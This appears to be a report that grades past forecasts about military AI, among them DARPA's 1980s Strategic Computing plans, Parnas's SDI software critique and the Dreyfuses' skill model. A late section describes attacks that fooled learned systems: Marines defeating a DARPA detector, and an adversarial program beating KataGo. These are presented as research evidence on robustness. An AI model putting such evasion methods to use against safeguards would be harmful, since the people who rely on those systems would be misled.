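John Cushman, a retired Army lieutenant general, wrote the appendix on battle management. It makes no dated predictions and argues from organisations and history. The panel had found a 1961 film about an Army command post in a van, with a computer to track and display the situation. More than twenty years later, Cushman wrote, field commanders had few if any of those functions, and soldiers had improvised most of what they did have. He thought the forces should master ordinary computers before trying AI, starting with jobs that sergeants did and putting engineers alongside the machines' users.

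Cushman gave two examples of success, SAGE and the carrier Carl Vinson. The carrier was a poor example because its software could not run in real time. But Cushman's advice fits what worked for FRESH, the ship-assignment program at Pearl Harbor, and later for Ukraine's Delta.

Cushman also pointed out that modern air and land warfare had no real experts, because nobody had experienced it. He proposed creating them by having commanders practise in realistic simulated wars. Engineers would watch, then question the successful commanders to get the rules. The proposal was ingenious, but the quality of the rules would depend on how good the simulated enemy was. The Air Force's 2025 planning trials had the same weakness.

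### The two letters

Everett wrote to Lederberg in March 1984 that he believed in the future of expert systems but did not think a thousandfold increase in computing capacity would help much at that time. "What we need is a much better understanding of the problems," he wrote. SAGE had tracked more than a hundred aircraft, directed interceptors and served about 60 operators on fewer than 100,000 instructions a second. DARPA estimated that the carrier system would need 10 billion, 100,000 times as many. Everett had noticed that people use up whatever capacity they have and then ask for more. He was inclined to trust someone who had done a good job on existing equipment and fallen a little short, and to distrust anyone who could do nothing useful without a new machine.

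Everett also thought DARPA was automating the wrong jobs first. Computers in command posts had so far made staffs larger, because the old staff stayed and the machines needed more people to run them. He wanted to start by replacing the least expert and most numerous people, and to keep enough people to improvise when a war did not go to plan.

Brooks backed him in May, in stronger language. In a year of visits, the panel had found only two or perhaps three expert systems in real operational use. Brooks called the carrier system a poor choice of application and said the commander's mind should be the last thing to replace. He thought machine planning was very primitive and combining information in real time was in an even worse state. He could not conceive of either improving enough on DARPA's schedule for a sane person to rely on a machine's battle plan.

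He was right about the schedule. DART comes closest to being an exception, but it scheduled troops and cargo rather than a battle. Automation has since come in roughly the order the two men recommended, starting with tracking, and automating whole plans is still experimental.

### Who came closer

The optimists' clearest dated forecast is in the appendix on autonomous vehicles by Charles Herzfeld, a former director of DARPA, and two co-authors. They wrote that, with enough support from the services, demonstrations in the early 1990s could show a reconnaissance drone interpreting its own pictures, reporting only a summary, and changing its mission according to what it saw. But the Predator drone, which first flew in 1994, sent its video to people on the ground, who had to watch it. Machines did not begin to label such video convincingly until Project Maven in 2017.

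Philip Shutler, a retired Marine general, and William Shields of the BDM Corporation examined what AI could do for aircraft. They ranked maintenance as the easiest use, planning before and after flights as the next easiest, and the hardest as combining data from many sensors with automated decisions for the pilot. They thought the technology for the hardest use would come too late for any aircraft whose design was finalized in the 1980s. They were right, and their ranking was good too, since the early military successes were programs for scheduling ships and cargo.

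Brooks made the most useful forecast, in an appendix that he called heretical. He thought the computer development that could most help American defence in the 1990s was a cheap, widely distributed one-chip computer running at 10 to 100 million instructions a second. He wrote that it could be in weapons and support systems by the early 1990s, and that nobody expected AI breakthroughs to be widely fielded by then. Commercial chips passed the lower speed before 1990 and the upper one soon afterwards. Brooks also saw that the civilian market was growing so large that the Pentagon would lose its power to steer it. Forty years later, companies serving civilian markets had built most of the AI in the Pentagon's command systems.

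The doubters made mistakes as well. Brooks thought a useful Pilot's Associate could be developed and deployed, but it never reached a front-line cockpit. Everett's doubts about speed suited the 1980s, when programmers still had to understand a problem before a machine could solve it. The vision and language models in Maven needed enormous amounts of computing, and they do things nobody can fully write down as rules. Everett had partly allowed for this. He wrote that AI might one day solve problems people did not understand, but that relying on it in 1984 was unreasonable and dangerous.

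One of the panel's worst errors was a prediction that no member disputed. The members called it "widely agreed" that conventional computers would reach fundamental limits by the end of the 1980s, so only new designs, chiefly parallel ones, could keep computing power growing. The same belief had encouraged DARPA to fund parallel machines and Japan to stake a national project on them. But single processors kept getting much faster every year until the early 2000s, when manufacturers began putting several on each ordinary chip.

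### The fifth generation

Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck made that project famous in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They warned Americans that Japan could dominate computing even if its project succeeded only in part. On defence, they wrote that the smart weapons of 1982 were wind-up toys compared with those that would be possible in a decade if the military applied AI. This prediction was about weapons rather than command, and DARPA's spending on AI largely met its condition. The guided bombs and missiles of 1993 were better than those of 1982, but they ran conventional software and did no reasoning.

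When Feigenbaum briefed Lederberg's panel in August 1983, he said that only a minority of AI problems needed heavy inference and that most needed a program to find and apply knowledge, according to the Defense Science Board minutes. This view is somewhat at odds with the alarm in the book, since the Japanese were building machines to do inference very fast.

Japan had spent roughly $400 million on the Fifth Generation project by the time it ended in 1992. The engineers had built parallel prototypes with hundreds of processors that could make more than 100 million logical inferences a second, at the low end of their target. They had also trained many researchers, and they gave their software away free. But few people wanted the machines, because ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap. Computers that could converse and reason like an expert had not appeared. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's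 warning that Japan would come to dominate computing was wrong.

Expert systems were doing better in business at the time. Muehlhauser cites estimates that by 1986 a program that configured orders was saving the computer maker DEC $40 million a year, and that by 1988 the chemical company DuPont was using 100 expert systems. At the same August meeting, Rick Hayes-Roth of Teknowledge, which built such systems, predicted that the armed forces would take about ten years to adopt them, much longer than industry, unless someone took special steps. DARPA took such steps at Pearl Harbor, and FRESH was in use within three years. But by 1993 the forces had only a handful of such programs.

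### An insider and an air force

In 1985 Mark Stefik, an AI researcher who had built expert systems, assessed DARPA's plan in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal. He judged it overscheduled but basically sound. He was right about the schedule for the battle management system, though the early language milestones were met on time. His view that the plan was sound is more a judgement of its direction than a forecast. Some of the research was sound, but the approach to battle management, which relied on ever more rules, was not.

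The Air Force was less cautious. In June 1985 Colonel Carl O'Berry, who ran its Rome Air Development Center in New York State, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the next few years would bring "absolutely amazing" demonstrations of battle management, a prediction too vague to check. He also thought his researchers had found a way to cut the 24-hour cycle for planning air strikes to minutes. A program would go through the candidate targets, the available bombs and aircraft, and the refuelling needs before the real planning began. However, the magazine reported that earlier attempts to combine battle data had brought limited results.

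O'Berry gave no year for the faster cycle he described. In the Gulf War, six years later, staffs still took about two days to prepare each day's air orders, and couriers flew copies to the aircraft carriers. The software in the Air Force's 2025 trials came close to his description, but it covered only a few steps of a cycle that still takes days.

| Claim | Deadline | Kind of reasoning | Grade at the deadline | Grade in 2026 |
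|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes a tenfold difference to defence (board, 1981) | 31 December 1999 | Expert judgement | Wrong | Partly right |
| Conventional computers reach fundamental limits (panel) | 31 December 1989 | Technical limits | Wrong | Right but late |
| Drones interpret their own pictures and change their missions (Herzfeld and co-authors) | 31 December 1993 | Expert judgement | Wrong | Right but late |
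| Automated combining of sensor data comes too late for aircraft designed in the 1980s (Shutler and Shields) | 31 December 1989 | Expert judgement | Right | Right |
| Cheap one-chip computers are ready for weapons and support systems (Brooks) | 31 December 1993 | Extending a measured trend | Right | Right |
| No AI breakthrough is in widespread military use (Brooks) | 31 December 1993 | Expert judgement | Right | Right |
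| Machine-made battle plans are not good enough to rely on (Brooks) | 30 September 1993 | Technical limits | Right | Right |
| Expert systems take about ten years to reach the forces (Hayes-Roth) | 31 December 1993 | Expert judgement | Partly right | Partly right |
| AI makes the smart weapons of 1982 look like toys (Feigenbaum and McCorduck) | 31 December 1993 | Expert judgement | Wrong | Right but late |
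| Japan's project wins it a dominant position in computing (Feigenbaum and McCorduck) | 31 December 1992 | Expert judgement | Wrong | Wrong |
| Strike planning takes minutes (O'Berry) | None given | Scaling up a demonstration | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded |

The prediction of a tenfold difference is partly right for 2026. Targeting staffs have seen gains of that size, but much of defence has not. Brooks's two negative forecasts covered only the early 1990s, so later progress does not make them wrong. They were also easier to get right than the others, because most ambitious technology arrives late.

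### What the summary left out

The members disagreed about how soon battle management and autonomous vehicles could work, and DARPA missed its goals in both. The early successes came in logistics, where no disagreement is recorded. Disagreement about an item on the list was therefore a more reliable sign of trouble than agreement was of success, as the forecast about conventional computers shows.

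A busy official could easily have missed the warning. The executive summary calls DARPA "absolutely right" to use three specific problems to drive its research, including planning battles at sea and in the air. Brooks called battle planning a poor choice but still endorsed the report. He agreed that specific applications should drive research, so he could accept the sentence as praise for the method. Many readers would have taken it as approval of the battle planner. Charles Fowler, the board's chairman, told the under secretary that the divergence of views was one of the report's useful features and urged him to read at least several of the appendices. But the attached implementation plan, which listed next steps for the services and DARPA, left out the dispute about timing.

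Alex Roland wrote in the preface to his and Shiman's history of the programme that its veterans seemed to want a consensus account that would still reflect their different opinions, and that he never found one.

The panel could have asked each of its eight members to estimate a year for each of the seven uses and published a count of the answers, though eight people are too few for percentages. Donald Michie did something similar in a 1972 survey, which Muehlhauser reprints. He asked 67 computer scientists when machines would match adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said later.

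## Critics who argued from the limits of software

Everett and Brooks thought DARPA had promised too much too soon. Other critics of the mid-1980s argued that some of what the Pentagon wanted could not be achieved on any schedule, because of how programmers write and test software or because of how people think. Most of their arguments have a narrow form, about 1980s technology, which has held up well, and a broad form, about computers in general, which has held up less well. Still, the learned systems of the 2020s fail in some of the ways the critics described.

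### Situations nobody foresaw

In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman assessed DARPA's plan on behalf of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group based in Palo Alto, California. The magazine Computers and People reprinted the assessment in 1985. The argument has five steps.

1. DARPA wants more automation because battles are getting faster, and better computers because battles are getting less predictable.
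2. Any program, with or without AI, responds properly only to a limited range of situations.
3. People deal with the rest by common sense, which draws on a huge background of experience.
4. Nobody can write that background down, because nobody knows in advance which part of it will matter.
5. So a program full of expert rules will react strangely to surprises, and war is full of surprises.

Their example was giving a friend directions to your house. You don't mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres, because the friend will know what to do about them.

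The critics' evidence came from the American missile warning system, which was deliberately oversensitive. A moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip, and an operator who put a training tape on the wrong drive had all set it off. Borning (1987) dates the chip failure to 1.26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, when a display at the Strategic Air Command near Omaha showed missiles coming from submarines. Every time, people had a few minutes to investigate and worked out that there was no attack.

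These cases support the second step better than the third. In 1980 officers checked the display against the radars and satellites that fed it, which showed nothing, and a program could make the same check. Programmers can also teach a computer about the moon quite easily once they know the moon is the problem. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an Edinburgh critique of the period, answers this point in its title. It criticized the belief that expert systems could make critical decisions fast from a mass of imprecise information, at a time when some missiles in Europe were eight minutes from their targets.

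Jonathan Jacky made the argument to general readers in *The Atlantic* in June 1985. He writes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a web page that collects these writings, that he believes his was the first popular article to explain that software would be a serious problem for missile defence. In 1987 he published a book chapter on DARPA's programme and the "wide-eyed" claims then being made about AI.

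Ornstein, Smith and Suchman were a little unfair to the plan when they wrote that it promoted the near-total replacement of people in critical decisions. The carrier system left the choice to the commander. But DARPA did expect missile defence to depend almost entirely on automation, and its director, Robert Cooper, strengthened the critics' case in April 1984. When a senator asked him to suppose that the president made a mistake, Cooper answered, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake."

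### The radar and the promise of quick changes

DARPA's planners knew about the problem of surprises, and gave the example of a radar that lost four aircraft when the group split up as it came over the horizon. Suppose one pair turns 15 degrees, one aircraft to the left and one to the right, and the other pair turns 45 degrees in the same way. At 250 metres a second, the first pair would be 1.3 kilometres apart after ten seconds and the second pair 3.5 kilometres apart. A radar still following the middle of the group would be pointing at empty sky.

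Before CPSR made its argument, DARPA had addressed it directly by promising that an expert system's knowledge "can be changed quickly to cope with changes in the environment." The program does not need to foresee everything if its users can add a rule after each surprise.

Rule-based software is a reasonable answer for a long war but a poor one for the first raid, because rules save time only on programming. Checking a new rule is also harder than it looks. If a new rule tells the radar to follow every echo separately when one echo becomes several, the enemy can drop a cloud of decoys and the radar will try to follow them all. The original designers wanted a radar that decoys would not confuse, and they may have made it follow the middle of a group partly for that reason.

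The systems also fell short of their promise in practice. War on the Rocks later described expert systems as able to handle only tightly defined inputs and as difficult to update and maintain. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* reports that mud another vehicle had tracked along the test road confused DARPA's driverless vehicle.

Critics claimed that nobody could write common sense down. Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, tried to do it by hand in the Cyc project, which he began in 1984. In 1986 he estimated that 250,000 rules would be enough. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and assertions, roughly a hundred times as many, and it had still not given computers general common sense. The critics were right about hand-written rules, but they did not consider that a machine might pick up much of the same background by reading, as language models now do.

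### A program that nobody could rehearse

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars, to study a shield of sensors and weapons on the ground and in orbit, and convened a panel on the computing. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for years on software for Navy aircraft, resigned from the panel on 28 June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays. The New York Times (1985) reported that Parnas reached his conclusions after the panel's first meeting and did not object to weapons work in general.

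Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in input causes a small change in output, so an engineer who has tested a bridge with 10 and 20 tonnes can trust it with 15. Software lacks this continuity, so a program can work for 15 and 17 but fail for 16. Testing every case is impossible even for modest programs, since 40 independent yes-or-no conditions give about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take 35 years to test at a thousand per second.

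Parnas argued that programmers get by through trial and error. They test a program for as long as they spent writing it, release it once errors turn up rarely enough, and keep fixing it while it is in use. The Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and notes on fixing programs covered the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam.

A missile shield would rule out each of these. Its programmers could not know what Soviet warheads and decoys would look like in an attack, because the Soviets could change them, or which satellites and links would survive the first strikes. Nobody could hold a realistic rehearsal, and the war would be over in an hour or so, too soon to find a fault and send out a corrected version. Parnas therefore concluded that nobody could ever have much confidence in the system, which is a weaker claim than that it would fail and much easier to defend.

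The shield would have had no realistic trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a hundred uses, a tester needs about 300 such trials in a row without a failure, because a system that failed once in a hundred uses would get through 300 trials only about 5 per cent of the time.

Parnas then reviewed the remedies others proposed. Better methods helped, but his own attempt to rebuild a single Navy aircraft program by the best academic methods, begun in 1977 and expected to take two to four years, was still unfinished. Mathematical proofs that a program does what its specification requires had covered only programs "well under 500 lines". Smith (1985), by the same Brian Smith who worked on the CPSR assessment, also counted small operating systems and compilers among the programs proved. Size matters less than the specification, though, because any specification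 for the shield would have rested on guesses about Soviet weapons, and a proof could show only that the program matched those guesses.

Parnas was hardest on expert systems. In the essay on AI, Parnas argued that the rules people give in interviews are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and that programmers add another rule for each case the old ones miss, until nobody can predict what the program will do. Parnas had read that the program for configuring VAX computers had become a nightmare to maintain. It may have been, but it was also saving its owner millions of dollars a year. Unlike the builders of a missile shield, though, the company decided when its products changed, and its customers didn't try to confuse the program. Parnas also asked where the shield's builders would find an expert to interview, since nobody alive had practice telling warheads from decoys in flight. Cushman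 had made the same point about air and land war.

The essays contain one forecast with a timeframe. Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources in the world, and that he did not "expect the next 20 years of research to change that fact".

### The replies of 1985

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, drafted a reply to the critics in the summer of 1985, titled *Computing for SDI*. He accused them of lending their authority to a political cause and argued that no law of computer science prevents even the most complex programs from being verified. He proposed using simulated attacks harsher than real ones, along with computer-checked proofs. He also pointed out that a defence need not be perfect to deter an attack.

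No theorem rules out a reliable shield, and Parnas did not offer such a theorem. Others had been less careful. *Statement on SDI* (1985) quotes Anthony Ralston, another computer scientist, as saying that "in no foreseeable future" was there any prospect of writing 10 million or 100 million correct lines of code. The reply works well against Ralston, because useful large programs have always contained errors. It does not address Parnas's argument, which he said did not depend on size.

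The drafts' best example was AT&T's telephone switching software, which worked when the company turned it on although nobody had tested it from end to end. The July draft gives its length as about 10 million instructions and the August statement as close to 50 million lines, so the writers did not know the program very well. The software was still a fair counterexample to the idea that software needs a full-scale rehearsal to work.

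On 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance network broke down and roughly half the calls failed. A new version of the software contained an error in the part that helped a switch recover from a fault. When one switch recovered and told its neighbours, the message could make them crash, and as they recovered they crashed others. The engineers took about nine hours to stop the failures by changing the software and cutting the message traffic, which is longer than a missile shield would have had.

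The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, gave the fullest reply. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the necessary software was within reach of technologies that "could be developed within the next several years". But it also called battle management the paramount problem of strategic defence, and it agreed with Parnas that software was running up against fixed limits of complexity and reliability. It proposed changing the design of the shield so that each group of satellites could fight mostly on its own, without constant instructions from a centre. The programs would then be simpler, and engineers could judge the whole system by testing small parts.

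The argument depends on the parts failing independently. If 10,000 warheads attack a defence with three layers, and each layer stops 80 per cent of what reaches it, 80 warheads get through (10,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three layers share one wrong assumption about what a decoy looks like, and each stops only 40 per cent, 2,160 get through (10,000 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). AT&T's switches had failed together because they all ran the same program. Loose coordination protects a system from the loss of its centre, but not from a mistake that every part shares. Parnas had already noted that software which keeps going after failures had worked only where the failures were independent and engineers could predict them from experience.

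CPSR arranged a debate on missile defence software at MIT in 1985, with Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT against two members of the panel, its chairman Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz of Caltech. Seitz argued for a hierarchy of semi-independent units. When Cohen cited the space shuttle as a large program that worked, Parnas answered that NASA can postpone a launch, whereas a president cannot ask the Soviet Union to postpone a war. In *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a guide to teaching the debate, Bowyer (2002) compares missile defence with chess programs, telephone exchanges, the shuttle, nuclear power stations and fighter jets on six sources of difficulty, such as an opponent who wants to fool the machine, and finds that only missile defence has all six in full.

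Bowyer judged that Parnas's argument was essentially correct and that Seitz had not refuted it, since Parnas was saying "We can't test it" and Seitz was saying "We can build it". That is slightly unfair to Seitz's side, because the panel's design was partly meant to address testing. The design's weakness is that engineers would test each small part against the same guesses about the enemy.

Parnas and the Eastport Study Group did not really disagree about deterrence. The group did not expect early versions of the defence to be nearly perfect, but valued them because they would make a Soviet planner unsure that an attack would succeed. The Soviets could not rehearse an attack either. Parnas's argument rules out the shield Reagan had asked for, which a country could rely on instead of its own missiles, but it is much weaker against a defence that only has to make an attacker hesitate.

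Congress's Office of Technology Assessment took up the question with an advisory panel that included Parnas and Seitz. Its report, *SDI* (1988), came out much closer to Parnas's view and called dependable software "a formidable challenge" because realistic testing would be difficult. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, written to dispute the study, describes it as finding a significant probability of catastrophic failure. Herbert Lin's *Scientific American* article, *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985), had been about as cautious, saying that reliable software for such a system "may be impossible".

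### What Parnas can be credited with

Nobody built the shield, but that doesn't show Parnas was right that the software was impossible to write, because nobody tried to write it. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the costs were enormous, and the weapons were also unproven. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it would take several more years of research just to find out whether the beam weapons were feasible. Later missile defences don't settle the matter either, because they face far smaller attacks and their engineers can fire them at real targets.

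The forecast therefore cannot be checked, and neither can the Eastport Study Group's. The group thought that a system of the decade 2000 to 2010 could be good enough to keep Soviet planners from being reasonably sure that an attack would succeed, if a future government chose to build one. No government did, and the Soviet Union dissolved before that decade began.

Parnas's forecast rested on a claim that can be tested without a missile shield, that two decades of research would not free complex military software from its dependence on realistic trials and repairs in use. That was right at the end of 2005. In February 2007 a group of F-22 fighters, among the most heavily tested aircraft in the world, lost much of their navigation and communications when they crossed the International Date Line on the way to Japan. They followed their tankers back to Hawaii, and programmers had a fix in about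 two days. Like the programmers flown by helicopter to Navy ships, they were repairing software already in service. Mathematical proof of software has advanced much further than Parnas expected. It now extends to whole operating-system kernels, and AI models have recently begun to write proofs themselves. But a proof would have caught the F-22 fault only if somebody had thought to include the date line in the specification.

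### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, both taught at Berkeley. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they argued that expert systems rest on a mistake about what experts know. They drew on earlier work, funded by the US Air Force, on how people acquire skills. That work describes five stages, illustrated here with a driver.

| Stage | How the driver decides |
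|---|---|
| Novice | Changes gear at fixed speeds, as the instructor said |
| Advanced beginner | Also goes by the sound of the engine |
| Competent | Has a plan, such as getting there quickly, and picks the rules that suit it |
| Proficient | Senses that the car is too fast for the bend, then works out what to do |
| Expert | Eases off without working anything out |

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued that people rely on rules mainly in the early stages of learning a skill. A driver who has seen thousands of bends recognises a new one as similar to others and knows what to do. If asked for rules, the driver will give the ones learned as a beginner, with a long list of exceptions. A program built from those answers should therefore become competent but not expert. The brothers thought this did not apply to fields where skill consists mainly of calculation or of checking long lists, such as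 configuring a computer.

Builders of expert systems replied that experts do follow rules that practice has made unconscious, and that patient interviewing can recover them. Defense Media Network reports that MYCIN, with about 600 rules, got 69 per cent of its test cases right, on a par with human experts. This is evidence against the Dreyfuses, but the test cases were on paper. Somebody else had examined the patient and turned what they saw into answers that MYCIN could use, and that work takes much of a doctor's skill.

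Evidence also came from people whose work resembles command. In the mid-1980s Gary Klein, a psychologist with a US Army contract, asked 26 experienced fire officers about 156 decisions they had made at fires. In about four out of five, they had not compared options. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of one thing to do and did it. DARPA's planners had described command as generating and evaluating options, which is closer to what staff colleges teach than to what these officers did. The Dreyfuses' account of skill looks right, and so does their narrow prediction, since no rule-based system of the period came near an experienced commander's judgement.

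Machines may still match the skill, and chess was the first clear case. A few pages after the CPSR assessment, Computers and People carried an estimate by the chess master David Levy that a program would play like a strong grandmaster some time between 1995 and 2000. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, mainly by examining some 200 million positions a second. It reached that level without a grandmaster's rules or intuition.

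Learned systems do roughly what the Dreyfuses said experts do. Maven's vision models have no definition of a tank and respond to whatever looks like the tanks in their training pictures. In a 1988 essay, the brothers accepted that networks trained on examples might escape their objection to rules, but they doubted that such networks would judge similarity as people do without something like a human body and human needs. That doubt raised a better question than the objection to rules did, and the recent evidence bears on it.

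### Learned systems in unfamiliar conditions

Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow, whereas a soldier who has never seen a tank in snow can still recognize one. Newer models have very probably narrowed this gap, and training on more pictures of snow would help, but developers have to anticipate the need for them.

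In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, tells a story similar to the one about the radar. DARPA engineers spent six days training a detector on Marines walking around. On the seventh day, they challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two shuffled along under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The detector missed all eight. This is an anecdote about one prototype, but the Marines defeated it in an afternoon without knowing how it worked.

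Go provides a more careful test. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games, mostly by letting KataGo surround a group of its stones while its other stones encircled KataGo's. A strong amateur learned this method and won with it. In a 2024 follow-up, the researchers tried to train the weakness away. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker. Retraining has replaced writing new rules, but it has the same limit, because it fixes only weaknesses that have already been found.

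In the Air Force's September 2025 planning trial in Las Vegas, by contrast, the best software produced valid plans about twice as often as people did, even though the problems were deliberately unfamiliar. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had assumed that people would cope with what the machines could not. But unlike in the Go and Marine cases, nobody in the trial was trying to fool the software. Learned systems can handle a new problem if it is described to them correctly, but they are much less dependable when an opponent controls their input, as is normal in war.

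### The grades

The critics rarely gave dates for their predictions. CPSR and Jacky were disputing DARPA's plan, so this report judges their narrow claim by the plan's deadline. That date is also a fair test of what the Dreyfuses said about rule-based systems. The broad claims have no deadline, but events can still refute them, so this report grades them as of 2026.

| Claim | Deadline | Kind of reasoning | Grade at the deadline | Grade in 2026 |
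|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based programs do not cope with battle situations their authors did not foresee (CPSR, Jacky) | 30 September 1993 | Technical limits | Right | Right |
| No computer responds reliably to situations its makers did not foresee (CPSR) | None given | Technical limits | Cannot be graded | Partly right |
| Nobody can build a trustworthy shield against a full missile attack (Parnas) | 31 December 2005 | Technical limits | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded |
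| Complex military software still needs realistic trials and repairs in use (Parnas) | 31 December 2005 | Technical limits | Right | Right |
| A shield could leave Soviet planners unsure of success (Eastport panel) | 31 December 2010 | Expert judgement | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded |
| Programs built from experts' rules do not match skilled commanders (the Dreyfuses) | 30 September 1993 | Technical limits | Right | Right |
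| No computer can match skilled human judgement (the broad reading of the Dreyfuses) | None given | Technical limits | Cannot be graded | Wrong |

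## Forecasts that speed would take people out of the decision

The critics of the 1980s doubted that anyone should trust a machine with decisions in war. Other forecasters thought armed forces would hand these decisions to machines anyway, because people would be too slow to make them.

1. Weapons, and the sensors that guide them, keep getting faster.
2. People don't, and beyond some point they cannot take in what is happening and respond in time.
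3. A side that lets machines respond will therefore beat a side that waits for a person.
4. Nobody wants to lose, so armed forces will let the machines decide.

The first two steps are fairly easy to check by measuring elapsed time. The third depends on the kind of fight, because a quick answer that wins a duel may not win a siege. The fourth assumes that armed forces care more about speed than about keeping control or avoiding mistakes.

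### Who made the argument

In *Moths to the Flame* (1996), a book about the effects of computers, Rawlins wrote that a commander has to see what is going on, decide, act and judge the effect before the enemy completes the same cycle. Rawlins expected this pressure to drive automation for about forty years, so the forecast runs until roughly 2036.

The Pentagon had been using the argument for some time. DARPA wrote in 1983 that faster, longer-range weapons had sped up battles, and that computers had spread through every level of military organisation as a result. It gave missile defence as the extreme case. But it also noted that commanders worried about autonomous systems during the transition from peace to war, when the rules for opening fire may change quickly.

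Donald Latham, the Pentagon's head of command, control and communications, told a conference in April 1984 that a missile shield would have to be "almost automatic". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fast Track For C3I* (1984), he said that to hit a missile while its booster was still burning, the defence would have to act within two to three minutes of launch. In that time a person or machine would also have to confirm that the launch was not friendly, and there were about 500 missile launches a year worldwide.

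Frank Barnaby, a British nuclear scientist, extended the forecast to all of war. Publishers Weekly's review of his book *The Automated Battlefield* (1986) reports a belief that warfare could become completely automated within 20 or 30 years, with no direct human intervention. The prospect alarmed Barnaby, who wanted purely defensive armies instead. In 2016, the later of those dates, people were still fighting wars directly, and Iraqi soldiers began to retake Mosul street by street.

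Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, gave the nearest dates. In *May the Smartest Machine Win* (1993), he imagined that several decades into the new century, encounters between weapons would be over in seconds or milliseconds, so the side with the better software would win. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he brought much of this forward to 2009. He predicted that by then people would generally be far from the battlefield, and unmanned intelligent aircraft, many no bigger than small birds, would dominate warfare. By 2019, he expected most flying weapons to be tiny, some as small as insects.

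Ross Dawson's *Ray Kurzweil*, a profile by a fellow futurist, counts Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 as successes. Raritania (2012), a blog, calls the claim about people being far from the battle "total nonsense" because of the huge American ground force in Iraq. The blog has the better case. The United States owned more than 5,300 drones by then, but most only carried cameras, and roughly 180,000 American troops were in Iraq and Afghanistan at the end of 2009. Kurzweil's own review, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), marked 89 of the book's 108 predictions "entirely correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

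Russia and Ukraine have since made small exploding drones by the million, and the air war is now much closer to the one Kurzweil predicted. Soldiers still hold the trenches, though, and people steer most of the drones by video. Even if the forecast had come entirely true, it would not have shown much about who makes the decisions, since a drone pilot in Nevada decides when to fire from thousands of miles away.

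### The machine commander

In *Technology and Command*, McClure (2000), a lieutenant colonel at the US Air Force's war college, took the argument furthest up the chain of command. McClure began with three ways of commanding. A commander who can see all the troops tells them what to do. As armies spread out, commanders either scripted the battle beforehand or gave their subordinates a goal and let them work out how to reach it. American officers now prefer the last method.

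McClure thought this last method needs large forces, because the whole must survive the mistakes of a few units. The smaller American forces of the 1990s could not survive as many mistakes, and commanders with new sensors would be tempted to direct everything themselves again. They would then receive more information than one brain could handle. The answer would be a "machine commander", which would make decisions and carry them out rather than help a person do so.

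The weakest part of the forecast is the return to direct control. An overloaded commander can delegate decisions to other people, as armies have usually done. Shared maps such as Ukraine's Delta also give junior officers much of the information that only a headquarters once had.

The paper also forecast that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second by mid-2000 and 1,000 trillion by 2004. They reached the first speed on time and the second in 2008, four years late. A single data-centre chip now outperforms the $94 million, 8,000-square-foot machine that McClure described as the state of the art. Yet no armed force has appointed a machine commander, so the obstacle was evidently not a lack of computing power.

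### Adams and the robot study

Thomas Adams, a retired US Army colonel, published *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001) in *Parameters*, the Army War College's journal. Singer's *In the Loop?* (2009) quotes his forecast that coming weapons would be "too fast, too small, too numerous", and their surroundings too complex, for people to direct. Adams added size and number to the usual argument about speed. Even if drones move at walking pace, a person who has time to think about one does not have time to think about a thousand. He also thought people were already becoming supervisors who would step in only when the system failed.

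In 2003 a small team at US Joint Forces Command, the headquarters then responsible for testing new ways of fighting, studied robots in "Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human out of the Loop". According to AFCEA's *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, the study concluded that autonomous, networked robots might be the norm by 2025. Singer dates the study to 2005, which would mean it looked two years less far ahead, but Robotic Nation's *Robots on the Battlefield* (2003) quotes the command's announcement of it from August 2003.

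The title overstated the team's plans. Gordon Johnson, its leader, said the robots would not replace people on the battlefield and would have to be at least as good as people, save lives and save money. They would do a wide range of jobs, including carrying supplies and clearing mines. Johnson's strongest example of the value of speed was a robot that would locate a sniper by sound and shoot back within a fraction of a second.

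By the end of 2025 networked drones were normal equipment in several armies, but most had a human pilot. The forecast was therefore right about networked robots but wrong about their autonomy. The US Army also fell far short of Congress's goal for unmanned ground vehicles by 2015, though that goal was not a forecast.

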